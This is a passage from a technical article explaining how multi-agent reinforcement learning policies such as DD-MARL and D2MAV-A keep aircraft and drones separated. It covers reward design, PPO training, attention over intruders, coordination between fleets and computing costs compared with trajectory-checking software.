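| Slows for four decisions, then holds | 5.2 nautical miles | −0.43 |

Moving beyond the 3-mile threshold raises B's reward by about 1.4, while continuing to the legal minimum of 5 miles adds only another 0.04. The policy therefore learned to meet a looser standard than the one a controller works to, though the designers could easily change this by setting the threshold at 5 miles.

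The simulation also checks distances only at the 12-second steps. Two aircraft at 450 knots that cross at right angles and pass 2.9 nautical miles apart are within 3 nautical miles of each other for about nine seconds, so their loss of separation can occur between two checks without a penalty.

D2MAV-A keeps this formula, with δ in place of β, and subtracts 0.001 whenever an aircraft chooses anything other than "hold". This penalty, which is tiny compared with the −1 for a loss of separation, is meant to stop aircraft from changing speed unnecessarily.

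The August 2020 revision of the D2MAV-A preprint gives δ as 0.05, ten times the earlier value, and this makes a large difference:

| Distance to nearest aircraft | Reward with 0.005 | Reward with 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | −0.085 | +0.05 |
| 5 nautical miles | −0.075 | +0.15 |
| Just under 10 nautical miles | −0.05 | +0.40 |
| More than 10 nautical miles | 0 | 0 |

With the printed value of 0.05, an aircraft would earn the most by staying just under 10 nautical miles from another, and three steps there would earn more than a loss of separation takes away. The value is almost certainly a misprint for 0.005. In 2021, Guo and colleagues used the same formula in a system built on D2MAV-A and stated that the two constants keep the reward between −1 and 0, which fits 0.005 but not 0.05. 0.005 is therefore the better value for reproducing the system from the preprint.

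Neither version penalises an aircraft for arriving late, although Brittain and Wei list minimising delay among their objectives. The later *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) subtracts a constant at every step, so a slower aircraft accumulates a larger penalty. It also lets aircraft change altitude, with a separate penalty for doing so. *AAM-Gym* (2022), a test environment for low-altitude air taxis and similar traffic, keeps the form of the reward but sets α to 1, which makes the penalty just outside the threshold much closer to the full −1.

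### Proximal policy optimisation

The network has two outputs. The first, the actor, is the policy, which gives a probability for each of the three speed choices. The second, the critic, is a single number V(s), which estimates the discounted total reward the aircraft will collect from state s onwards. In DD-MARL, the two share most of their weights. A layer of 32 nodes condenses the data about the intruders. The network then joins the result to the ownship's data and passes both through two layers of 256 nodes, which lead to both outputs.

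During training, each aircraft picks its action at random according to the three probabilities, so it sometimes tries a choice that the policy currently rates as poor. Brittain and Wei preferred this kind of policy to one that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, because an aircraft can't be sure what the others will do. Training then compares what happened with what the critic expected:

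Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

Advₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Rₜ is the sum of the rewards received over the next k steps and the critic's estimate of everything after that. The advantage, Advₜ, is positive if things went better than expected after the action and negative if they went worse.

The obvious next step is to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. The trouble is that one unusual batch of episodes can then change the weights so much that it ruins a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a training algorithm designed to prevent this. It compares the new policy with the one that collected the data:

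ρₜ(θ) = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

In this ratio, θ stands for the network's weights, aₜ is the action the aircraft took in state sₜ, π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy now gives to that action, and π_old(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability it gave before the update. A ratio of 1.1 means that the action has become 10% more probable. Training adjusts θ to increase this quantity:

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜ(θ) · Advₜ, clip(ρₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Advₜ ) ]

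E is the average over all the steps in the batch. The clip function keeps the ratio unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Brittain and Wei set ε to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose that, in the crossing example, the critic estimates the value of B's present state as −1.2 and the policy gives "slow down" a probability of 0.40. In one episode B slows in good time and its return is −0.43, which gives an advantage of 0.77. Raising the probability of slowing increases L until the probability reaches 0.48, which is 1.2 times its old value. Beyond that the clipped term stays constant, so this batch does not push the probability any higher. In another episode B holds its speed and its return is −1.88, which gives an advantage of −0.68. If "hold" also had a probability of 0.40, lowering it would increase L only until it reached 0.32.

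Taking the smaller of the two terms allows training to correct an update that went the wrong way. If the probability of slowing had fallen to 0.30, the ratio would be 0.75, and the unclipped term would be the smaller one. That term still depends on the weights, so training can push the probability back up. Clipping only slows changes to the policy, so over thousands of episodes a probability can still move as far as the evidence supports.

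The critic learns at the same time by reducing (Rₜ − V(sₜ))², the squared difference between its estimate and the result. D2MAV-A also adds to the objective an entropy term, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the three choices. Entropy is highest when each choice has a probability of one third, and zero when one choice is certain. Rewarding a little entropy keeps aircraft trying different actions, so the policy does not settle too early on one, such as always slowing down.

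All aircraft share the same weights, which the system updates at the end of each episode from the experience of every aircraft in the sector. Brittain and Wei ran 20,000 episodes for the sector with two intersections and 5,000 for the merging one. The 2023 version of the system replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, which also trains an actor and a critic and rewards entropy.

### From three intruders to any number

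Giving the network only the three nearest intruders as input keeps it simple, but a fourth aircraft has no effect on the decision, however dangerous it is. Raising the limit to ten would leave most of the input slots empty in light traffic, and the designers would still have to guess the largest number of intruders that could matter. The D2MAV-A preprint compares this fixed-limit approach with two that accept any number of intruders.

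A recurrent network reads the intruders one after another. It keeps a list of numbers as a memory and updates it with each aircraft, and the list stays the same length however many intruders there are. The version tested here, long short-term memory (LSTM), has extra components that control how much of the old memory to keep at each update. The order of reading affects the result, which is a weakness for this purpose. The aircraft around B have no natural order, unlike the words in a sentence, so a designer has to impose one, for example by distance. Some information about the first aircraft may also be lost by the time the network has read the last.

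D2MAV-A uses attention, which looks at all the intruders together and computes how much weight to give each one. Let s be a list of numbers that describes the ownship and hᵢ a list that describes intruder i, both after an initial layer of the network. In its common multiplicative form, attention takes three steps:

score: eᵢ = sᵀWhᵢ

weight: wᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

context: c = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

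W is a table of weights that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The first line multiplies the ownship's numbers by W and by each intruder's numbers to give each intruder a single score. The second turns the n scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third uses them to form a weighted average of the intruders' lists. The context c has the same length whatever n is, so the network can join it to the ownship's numbers and pass the result through ordinary layers to get the three probabilities.

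If B has three intruders with scores of 2, 0.5 and −1, their weights are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, so the context depends mostly on the first aircraft. Adding a fourth with a score of 2 changes the weights to 0.44, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.44. Reordering the aircraft does not change the context, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Attention can also partly replace the two eligibility rules in DD-MARL. An aircraft that has crossed ahead and is flying away can receive a weight near zero without an explicit rule, if that proved useful in training. Guo and colleagues, whose 2021 system is built on D2MAV-A, feed in every intruder. Their inputs also include each aircraft's location and heading, and both aircraft's distances from the intersection, so they capture more of the geometry than the 2019 list did.

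Because the weights in the average always add up to 1, two intruders described by identical numbers produce the same context as one. Real aircraft are never identical, but the example shows that a weighted average describes the kind of traffic near the ownship better than the amount.

Transformers, which stack several layers of attention, came next. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) applies one to aircraft separation.

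### What the network never computes

For the crossing pair, forward integration would predict a closest approach of 2.1 nautical miles in 5.5 minutes, then test possible changes of path. The learned policy instead multiplies and adds its 30 numbers, layer by layer, to produce a probability for each action, for example 0.7 for slowing down, 0.2 for holding speed and 0.1 for speeding up. It does not predict either aircraft's position or their passing distance, and it does not test how B's new speed would affect a third aircraft.

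The inputs contain enough information to anticipate the encounter. Both aircraft are flying at 450 knots, and their distances to the crossing differ by 3 nautical miles. At a right-angled crossing they will therefore pass 3/√2, or 2.1, nautical miles apart. A network could learn to respond to that difference in distance, and a good policy for this sector must rely on something similar. But its response would be an approximation spread over thousands of weights and fitted to the traffic in the simulator. Nobody could extract a predicted distance from those weights and check it against the real one afterwards, the way Pepper and colleagues checked predicted descents.

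The reward does not supply a forecast either. If neither aircraft acts, B is more than 10 nautical miles from A for the first four and a half minutes, and its reward is zero at each of those steps. The penalty begins only in the last minute or so, at about −0.06, and first reaches −1 at the 27th step after the present one, when it is too late for a speed change to help. Anything that makes B slow down now, while it is still 58.7 nautical miles from A, has to come from earlier episodes in which aircraft in similar positions lost separation.

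The critic passes that information back to earlier states. After enough losses of separation, it gives a low value to the states just before them. Because the formula for Rₜ uses the critic's estimate of the state k steps later, states k steps earlier then begin to receive low values too, and so on back towards the moment when the two aircraft were far apart. Once the early states have accurate values, slowing down at that stage has a positive estimated advantage, and PPO makes it more probable. A near miss several minutes ahead can affect the decision only through these values learned in training. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and the policy chooses actions using its trained weights.

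This makes varied training traffic and a discount factor close to 1 very important. If a kind of encounter rarely came up in training, its early states would have inaccurate values, and no later calculation would correct them.

Two systems from January 2026 address the problem by including a prediction in the reward. The transformer study bases part of its reward on an extrapolated time to loss of separation. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) projects both aircraft forward over a set length of path and penalises the policy if the smallest predicted distance is below 5 nautical miles or otherwise small. The penalty grows as the aircraft get closer. If the projection reached the crossing, B would be penalised as soon as the conflict became predictable, several minutes before the 2019 reward changed from zero. The simulator does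 the extra calculation during training, so the trained network still chooses each action in a single pass.

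## How do aircraft coordinate when each decides for itself?

When a controller slows one of two converging aircraft, the other can safely hold its speed, because the same person instructs both. Under Brittain and Wei's proposal, each aircraft chooses its own action, with no one overseeing them all. It receives the others' broadcast positions and speeds but acts before it knows what they have chosen.

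### For and against deciding on board

One argument for making decisions on board is robustness. Hoekstra (2002), in *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance*, contrasted a fault on one aircraft with the loss of a control centre's radar display, which endangers every converging pair in the sector. In the system he studied, each aircraft manoeuvres as if the other will do nothing, so an aircraft that still works can resolve the conflict alone, and the pair loses separation only if both fail. Identical copies of a neural network weaken this argument, because a flaw in the training affects every aircraft at once.

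Another argument for decentralisation is capacity. A sector can hold only as many aircraft as its controller can attend to. When separation is handled on board, each additional airliner adds a crew who deal only with their own conflicts and need not wait for a turn on the radio. In Hoekstra's simulator, controllers gave up once traffic exceeded twice the density of the day. The on-board system remained manageable at more than ten times that density, although he had not yet tested this in a formal experiment. The comparison supports automation at least as much as decentralisation, since a computer on the ground would not have the controller's limits either.

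The main drawback is that no agreed plan covers all the aircraft. Ribeiro (2023), in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, notes that decentralised methods cannot guarantee the best overall solution for more than two aircraft. One result is knock-on conflicts, which detours make more likely because they take up more airspace. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Enabling Safe and Efficient Separation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a domino effect. Responsibility is also less clear, because two aircraft can each act sensibly and still lose separation.

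Hoekstra thought that people overestimated the danger of knock-on conflicts. He simulated circular conflicts of 8 and then 16 aircraft without allowing climbs or descents, and the aircraft resolved them without a loss of separation. However, all the aircraft followed the same geometric rule, so the result may not hold for learned policies or for a mixture of policies.

### Free flight

Research on self-separation dates back to the 1990s, when it was called "free flight". From 1997, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR worked with NASA and the Dutch civil aviation authority on a concept in which crews would choose their own routes and altitudes and keep themselves apart. Software on board extrapolated each aircraft's motion five minutes ahead and suggested manoeuvres using the modified voltage potential method. Aircraft coordinated by following two rules. An aircraft in a conflict had to resolve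 it if possible and could never reduce the predicted passing distance, and no aircraft could start a manoeuvre that would create a new conflict within the look-ahead.

Eighteen airline pilots tested the concept in a simulator, at up to three times the average Western European traffic density and with conflicts up to nine times as frequent as normal. By the last half-day, they rated their mental effort at about 27 on a scale from 0 to 150, the same as pilots had reported when cruising under ordinary air traffic control. At triple density, they rated safety slightly lower than in controlled flight in normal traffic, but the difference was not statistically significant. These ratings are pilots' opinions and do not measure how often aircraft would lose separation in service.

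Later programmes varied in how much responsibility they would hand over to pilots. *NASA Langley and NLR Research of Distributed Air/Ground Traffic Management* (Ballin, Hoekstra and colleagues) describes a plan to share decisions among crews, controllers and airline operations staff. The European iFly project, which ran from 2007 to 2011, studied giving pilots full responsibility (Blom and Klompstra, 2012, *iFly Publishable Final Activity Report*).

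Free flight relied on written rules that every aircraft followed, whereas a learned policy has no such rules for coordination. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes coordination in one policy for small drones as implicit, because it emerges from the rewards and no explicit constraint requires it.

### Why separate learners destabilise one another

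A small game from *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows what can go wrong when each aircraft learns alone. If we apply it to two aircraft, A and B, approaching a crossing, both receive the same reward, which depends on what they do together:

| | B holds speed | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A holds speed | 0 | 2 |
| A slows down | 2 | −1 |

Suppose A and B both hold at first. Each learns in training that slowing down would raise the reward from 0 to 2 if the other kept holding. Both slow down, and the reward falls to −1. Each then learns that holding would be better, so both switch back. Groot and colleagues describe such agents as chasing "a constantly moving target".

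*A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* gives this instability as the reason for centralised training with decentralised execution. In its system, D2MAV-A, the training program runs 30 episodes in parallel with a fixed policy, then pools the experience of all the aircraft, updates one network and gives every aircraft the new copy. PPO's clipping discourages large changes at each update. After training, each aircraft acts alone on what it observes.

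Because both aircraft in the game share a network, they slow down with the same probability, p. Their expected reward is 4p(1 − p) − p², which is highest at p = 0.4. Small updates would settle there instead of swinging back and forth. But the expected reward at that point is only 0.8, compared with 2 if one aircraft always slowed and the other always held.

Like its predecessor, D2MAV-A penalises only the two aircraft involved in a loss of separation, whichever caused it, so both have a reason to act. If all the aircraft in a 30-aircraft test sector shared the penalty, it would lower the scores of 28 that were not in the encounter, which would make it harder to learn which actions mattered.

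The drawback is that an aircraft can cause a knock-on conflict without being penalised. If it slows and forces the aircraft behind it into the path of a third, only the other two receive the −1. Groot and colleagues therefore propose a measure of global safety. In their earlier experiments with aircraft changing altitude layers, two of four learned models limited the increase in conflicts even without such a measure in the reward.

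### Two aircraft with mirror-image observations

Suppose aircraft A and B are each 40 nautical miles from a right-angled crossing, flying at 450 knots. If neither acts, they collide there after 320 seconds. Their observations are mirror images because each has an intruder at the same distance from the crossing and at the same speed. A deterministic policy, which always gives the same action for the same observation, therefore gives both the same advice.

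If both aircraft slow by one knot a second for four decisions, they reach 402 knots and collide after about 355 seconds instead. Their observations still match after every step, so their next actions match too, and no sequence of speed advisories from this policy can separate them.

Choosing actions at random can break the tie. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves how well this can work in a game where agents have only one chance. The agents form two fixed groups of equal size, and each agent picks one of two actions. They earn a reward of 1 only if everyone in one group picks one action and everyone in the other group picks the other. If all the agents share a policy, they do best by picking each action with equal probability. Two agents then succeed half the time, but ten succeed only about 0.2% of the time.

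Aircraft are more likely to break a tie because they choose again every 12 seconds. If each slows with probability 0.7, holds with probability 0.2 and speeds up with probability 0.1, the two choose the same action 54% of the time, and the chance that they are still tied after five decisions is about 5%. Breaking the tie does not by itself keep them far enough apart, though. If one slows by 12 knots and both then hold, they pass only about 0.7 nautical miles apart. The policy has to build on that small difference by slowing the aircraft behind and letting the other go ahead.

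With random choice, the same traffic can produce different advice on different runs, and a controller could not know in advance which aircraft would slow down. Always taking the most probable action would make the advice repeatable but would bring back the tie.

Route labels avoid this problem. In Brittain and Wei's design, A's input includes route 1 and B's includes route 2, so the network can learn that traffic on route 2 gives way. The advice can then be fully predictable to someone who has discovered this convention by testing. However, the convention may not apply in another sector, and it delays only the traffic on route 2.

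A written priority rule is easier to predict. Under the usual right-of-way rule for converging aircraft, an aircraft gives way to traffic on its right. If A is flying east and B is flying north, B is on A's right, so A slows and B continues unchanged. In an exact head-on conflict, Hoekstra's system has both aircraft turn right, which moves them apart.

If B has priority and simply relies on A to give way, a fault on A leaves the conflict unresolved, and the pair loses the robustness that Hoekstra valued. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) warns that giving one aircraft a priority path can also spread conflicts through the surrounding traffic. It proposes coordinating manoeuvres for the affected aircraft, which takes away some of their independence.

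Exact ties rarely last in real traffic, because small differences in position and speed break them. But Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution* that aircraft can also block each other without an exact tie. In their example, two aircraft are on crossing paths, and each has a safety system that makes the smallest safe turn. If one turns left and the other turns right, the aircraft can end up flying in parallel, each preventing the other from crossing.

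To get past each other, two aircraft must choose the same side. Qi and colleagues give each aircraft a number that represents its preference for left or right. When the two block each other, the formula that updates these numbers becomes very sensitive, so a slight preference quickly grows into a shared choice. The method needs no messages or preset rules, but the proofs cover only two aircraft flying at constant speed.

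### When operators fly different policies

Airlines that share a sector might buy different policies. Suppose one supplier's policy has learned in training that the aircraft on route 1 gives way, and another's has learned that the aircraft on route 2 does. If an aircraft with the first policy is on route 1 and one with the second is on route 2, both slow down, but if they swap routes, neither slows down.

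Research on simpler games suggests that such mismatches are a risk. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that learned policies may fail to cooperate even with partners trained by the same algorithm from a different random starting point. In a guessing game in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), two policies with incompatible signalling conventions score −10 together, while a policy that avoids such conventions can score 7. More randomness in training helped produce compatible policies. But when openly revealing the answer carried a larger penalty, the randomness needed for compatibility also led one player to give up instead of cooperating.

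Free-flight researchers dealt with a similar mixture by setting which aircraft would act first. In one of Hoekstra's trials, controllers checked for conflicts 8 minutes ahead for aircraft without the new equipment, while the systems on equipped aircraft checked only 5 minutes ahead. The controlled aircraft therefore gave way before the others received an alert. Pilots reported the lowest workload under this arrangement, but controllers reported the highest.

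### The 2026 study of mixed drone fleets

In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), Sharifi, Kim and colleagues tested whether drones flown by two companies' learned policies could share airspace. They used BlueSky to simulate 20 delivery drones over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Each company had ten drones, split between two of the four fixed routes, which were each about 10.3 kilometres long. The companies' routes merged at two points and then crossed at a third.

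The stronger type of drone could fly at up to 44.9 metres a second and detect others within 1,000 metres. The weaker type had a top speed of 30.1 metres a second and a detection range of 750 metres. Each company trained its own attention network with PPO, using only its own drones' experience, and did not share its policy. Every three seconds, each drone slowed down, held its speed or sped up. A drone received a reward of −1 for coming within 100 metres of another, the study's threshold for a near mid-air collision, and smaller penalties at distances up to 500 metres. The simulator removed both drones after a near mid-air collision.

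Sharifi and colleagues compared the learned policies mainly with a hand-written policy based on traffic on the same and conflicting routes, and on the distances to the next waypoint and to the nearest drone behind. A random policy was a weak second baseline. They trained the learned policies for 2,500 episodes from each of five random starting points, then ran 300 evaluation episodes.

| Company A | Company B | Near mid-air collisions per episode | Successful drones out of 20 | Average flight time, A and B (minutes) |
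|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, strong | Random, weak | 7.99 | 3.96 | – |
| Rules, strong | Rules, weak | 0.77 | 18.53 | 5.88 and 7.13 |
| Learned, strong | Learned, weak | 0.22 | 19.55 | 7.23 and 8.94 |
| Learned, strong | Rules, weak | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.58 and 7.60 |
| Rules, strong | Rules, strong | 0.53 | 19.42 | 5.05 and 5.05 |
| Learned, strong | Learned, strong | 0.30 | 19.79 | 7.42 and 7.54 |
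| Learned, strong | Rules, strong | 0.14 | 19.90 | 5.46 and 5.02 |

Two learned fleets had fewer near mid-air collisions than two rule-based ones, but most of the reduction was between drones of the same company. With unequal drones, the rate within companies fell from 0.50 to 0.05 per episode, while the rate between companies fell only from 0.25 to 0.15. With identical drones, the rate between companies fell only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.26. The paper's text places most of the remaining events at the merges, but its table puts them all at the crossing for two learned fleets with unequal drones.

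A learned fleet was safest alongside a rule-based one, probably because the rule-based policy stayed fixed during training and the learning fleet did not have to adapt to a changing policy. Sharifi and colleagues call this combination less efficient because it earned a lower total reward, but both fleets' flights were shorter than when both fleets were learned.

They also conclude that the learned policies favoured stronger drones, since the weaker fleet took 24% longer. Much of that gap probably reflects the drones themselves, because the weaker type would take 49% longer to fly the route at top speed with no other traffic. The comparison with identical drones is more informative. There, the learned fleet took about 9% longer than the rule-based one, so it may have given way more often.

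The two learned fleets trained alongside each other. In both, each drone's input included only drones that would reach the next merge or crossing before it, so the one behind had to respond to the one ahead. This rule settles which drone responds in many encounters before training begins. Coordination would be harder between fleets from two suppliers that trained separately, with different inputs.

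Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, provide some evidence on unfamiliar partners by flying drones controlled by language models among rule-based drones. A model trained to imitate the rules chose the same action as the rules in 88% of test cases, while a model trained by reward did so in 53%. In the third of three scenarios, the reward-trained model had fewer near mid-air collisions per episode than the imitation-trained model when flying with its own kind (0.6 against 0.8), but more when flying with rule-based drones (1.7 against 1.1). Each figure comes from ten episodes and varies widely, so these differences are only suggestive.

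These results carry over to airliners only in part. A strong drone braking at the study's maximum rate could stop from full speed in about 26 seconds and 590 metres, well within its detection range. An airliner cannot stop, so its policy has to determine which aircraft gives way several minutes before the crossing. The drone study's collision rates do not apply to airliners either, and it counted approaches within 100 metres, far less than the 5 nautical miles that airliners need. Ribeiro doubts more generally that the same methods will suit manned and unmanned aircraft, because their performance and separation distances differ. The finding most likely to apply to airliners is that policies coordinate better within a fleet than between fleets, because that follows from how they learn.

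## How much computing does a learned policy save?

Trained networks and software that checks predicted paths both run quickly, and in an ordinary en-route sector the difference is probably too small to matter. In 2019 Brittain and Wei called forward integration computationally expensive, but they gave no timings for it or for their own network. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* repeated the claim in 2020, again without timings. No later study appears to have timed both methods on the same traffic. The best available answer combines a count of the arithmetic operations with separate measurements of each part.

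### An estimate for 30 aircraft

The figures below are estimates for a hypothetical sector of 30 aircraft, with software that looks 20 minutes ahead in 10-second steps. They include only multiplications and exclude the time spent moving data.

The 30 aircraft form 435 pairs, and each path has 120 positions, so comparing every pair takes 52,200 distance checks. For each horizontal check, the program squares the east–west and north–south distances and compares the sum of the squares with the square of the separation minimum. That is two multiplications per check, or about 104,000 in total. Testing 50 candidate trajectories for one aircraft against the other 29 adds 174,000 checks, or 348,000 multiplications.

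One query of the 2020 network, D2MAV-A, with 29 intruders takes almost 200,000:

| Part of the network | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| First layer for the ownship | 640 |
| First layer for the 29 intruders | 25,984 |
| Attention | 40,192 |
| Two layers of 256 nodes | 131,072 |
| Outputs | 1,024 |
| Total | 198,912 |

Querying the learned policy for one aircraft takes nearly twice as many multiplications as comparing every pair of aircraft in the sector. Querying it for all 30 aircraft takes about 6 million multiplications.

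Both loads are small even for an old computer. Isaacson and Erzberger compared the paths of 800 aircraft in under 10 seconds on a workstation that ran 340 million instructions a second. If the time scales with the number of pairs, comparing 30 aircraft would have taken about 14 milliseconds. The policy's 30 queries would have taken at least 18 milliseconds on the same machine, even at one multiplication per instruction.

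The network also has an easier task than a full resolver, since its aircraft stay on fixed routes and change only their speed. A checker with the same restriction could try 20 cruising speeds for one aircraft with 69,600 distance checks, or about 139,000 multiplications, which is fewer than one query of the network takes. Level flight along a known route at constant speed also needs almost no integration. So for the task in the 2019 and 2020 tests, a simple forward check might need less arithmetic than the network. But it would have to assume that the other aircraft hold their speeds, while the network can learn in training how they tend to respond.

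### Computing realistic paths

The software can check distances only between paths it has already computed. For an aircraft that climbs, descends or turns, it must first integrate the equations of motion. A 20-minute path in one-second steps takes 120,000 operations if each step takes 100, which is only a plausible guess. Comparing that path with 29 others takes about 7,000 multiplications. On these assumptions, computing 50 candidate trajectories takes 6 million operations, roughly as many as querying the network for all 30 aircraft.

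Measured times for trajectory prediction are also modest. According to HPCwire's *Making the Skies Friendly with GPUs* (2012), NASA's baseline software took about 10 minutes to predict a day's flights for 35,000 aircraft, or 17 milliseconds per aircraft. At that rate, 50 candidates would take less than a second. A prototype that ran on a graphics processor did the whole job in under 2.5 seconds. Graphics processors speed up this work because they can compute many separate paths at once, so a single path would gain much less. NASA's software predicted traffic for a whole day, and a tool that issues instructions might need a more detailed and slower model.

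### Searching for a clear path

Searching for a manoeuvre that works may also take a lot of computing. In *Solution space path planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) timed such a search in a simulation of the Delta sector, which the Maastricht centre controls above the Netherlands. Their program lays a grid over the sector and finds the points that an aircraft can reach in a straight line without losing separation. Judging by total flight time, it extends the most promising path to one of these points, and repeats this until the path reaches the exit. A path can have up to five turning points. The program plans the aircraft one after another and treats the paths it has already planned as fixed.

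The test was deliberately hard, with 20 aircraft entering at once at the same level, on direct routes that could cross at around 100 points. On a laptop, the fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft and found a clear path for 98.95% of aircraft. Planning for all 20 therefore took about 64 milliseconds.

A fuller version also tracks the direction from which an aircraft reaches each point, because that limits where it can turn next. It took 91 to 403 milliseconds per aircraft, depending on how it detected conflicts, and raised the success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. The slowest form averaged about 8 seconds for all 20 aircraft and took 33 seconds in the worst case, well beyond a 12-second radar cycle.

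These times are for a simplified model in which Zou and colleagues assumed level flight, constant speed, instant turns and no prediction error. Running a full trajectory prediction for every path in the search would take much longer. It would take less computing to search with the simple model, then run the full prediction only for the best few paths.

Choosing manoeuvres for many aircraft together takes far more computing. Alligier, Durand and Alligier (2018), in *Efficient Conflict Detection for Conflict Resolution*, considered 161 alternative paths for each aircraft. With 15 aircraft, this meant comparing 2.7 million pairs of paths, each with an allowance for uncertainty. A graphics processor did this in 30 milliseconds, about a hundred times faster than an ordinary processor. The software must then choose one path for each aircraft, and there are about 10³³ combinations, far too many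 to try in turn.

Brittain and Wei's description fits this kind of search best. *Cluster & Disperse* (2025) reviews earlier resolution methods, including one that took about 140 seconds with 60 aircraft and others with time limits of 300 or 600 seconds. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Optimisation for Air Traffic Management* (2015), a method already demonstrated in cruise-like conditions took up to 33 seconds per update for 20 aircraft.

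Software can often stop such a search early without losing much. *Plan-and-Avoid*, which coordinates traffic around an aircraft making a forced landing, limits its optimiser to one second. Most runs hit that limit, but the mix of manoeuvres was similar to that in runs allowed 15 seconds.

### How the costs grow with traffic

The next table extends the estimate to heavier traffic, assuming that the software compares every pair of aircraft and that the network receives data on all other aircraft.

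| Aircraft | Distance checks for all pairs | Distance checks for 50 candidates for one aircraft | Multiplications for one query | Multiplications for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52,200 | 174,000 | 199,000 | 6 million |
| 100 | 594,000 | 594,000 | 280,000 | 28 million |
| 800 | 38 million | 4.8 million | 1.1 million | 869 million |

The number of aircraft pairs grows roughly with the square of the traffic. In heavy traffic, the network's total computation does too, because every aircraft processes data on every other. The learned policy's advantage is in the computation for each aircraft. As traffic rises from 30 to 800 aircraft, the computation for one query of the policy grows about 5-fold, while the computation for testing 50 candidates grows about 28-fold. The 2019 network, which takes in only three intruders, needs about 77,000 multiplications at any traffic level.

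In practice, both methods can ignore many aircraft. Isaacson and Erzberger's program discarded most pairs by altitude, and D2MAV-A leaves out aircraft on routes that do not conflict with the ownship's. The 800 aircraft in the last row are more than Isaacson and Erzberger expected in two control centres at peak times, so one sector would need far less computing than that row shows.

The time a search takes also depends on its look-ahead distance and resolution. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) reports that a method looking one time step ahead took less than half as long as one looking two steps ahead, though part of the difference may have come from aircraft getting stuck under the two-step method. In Zou and colleagues' fastest version, reducing the grid spacing from 5 nautical miles to 2 increased the time from 0.48 to 6.3 milliseconds per aircraft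 and raised the success rate from 96.15% to 99.15%. A trained network takes the same time per query however far ahead it was designed to plan, because the computation for that planning was done during training.

### What moves into training

Brittain and Wei trained their first network for 20,000 episodes in under four days and said this took little computing. D2MAV-A ran 30 episodes in parallel, which cut the time for 100,000 episodes from 5–8 days to 3–5 hours on one workstation with a 16-core processor and a graphics card. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* reports that its distributed setup made training ten times as fast.

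The 2020 paper's figures do not quite agree. It also gives 15 to 20 minutes for 908 episodes, or about 1 to 1.3 seconds each. At that rate, 100,000 episodes would take between 28 and 37 hours, which is still a modest amount of computing for a policy that might be used for years.

Much of the training time goes on forward integration, because the simulator has to move every aircraft forward between decisions. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026), for example, trains drone policies with a point-mass model that moves each aircraft forward in one-second steps. A forward-integration checker does a similar calculation, but it starts from the current traffic, while the simulator uses invented traffic. Training then stores what proved useful in the network's weights.

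Some training programs also detect conflicts. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (January 2026) extrapolates the time until each pair of aircraft would lose separation. If the shortest time for an aircraft, T, is within the look-ahead L, the reward includes a penalty proportional to (L − T)/L. With a look-ahead of five minutes, a loss of separation predicted in four minutes would bring a fifth of the maximum penalty, and one predicted in one minute would bring four-fifths.

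Training covered about 75 days (6.5 million seconds) of simulated traffic, with a decision every second. If ten aircraft were present on average, that would mean almost 300 million extrapolations for pairs of aircraft. The trained network does not repeat these extrapolations, but it could estimate the same times from the distances and relative speeds in its inputs.

If a computer replanned all 20 aircraft in Zou and colleagues' sector every 12 seconds, taking 64 milliseconds each time, it would spend about four hours computing in a month of continuous operation. D2MAV-A's reported training took roughly as long, so by this rough comparison a policy would need about a month to save as much computing as its training used. The true period would be longer, because the training workstation was much more powerful than the laptop used for replanning. A policy used in many sectors would still make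 up for its training quickly, but one that needed retraining after every change of route might never do so.

More realistic training takes more computing. Pepper and colleagues' model of London's airspace runs at about 50 times real time for one sector, or 10 times for all of them. Simulating 10,000 hours of traffic would therefore take more than eight days for one sector and about six weeks for the whole airspace. Running several copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing.

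Predictions made in advance also can't use information from the day of the flight. A checker on the ground can use a new wind forecast in its next cycle, but D2MAV-A has no input for wind.

### Where the saving matters

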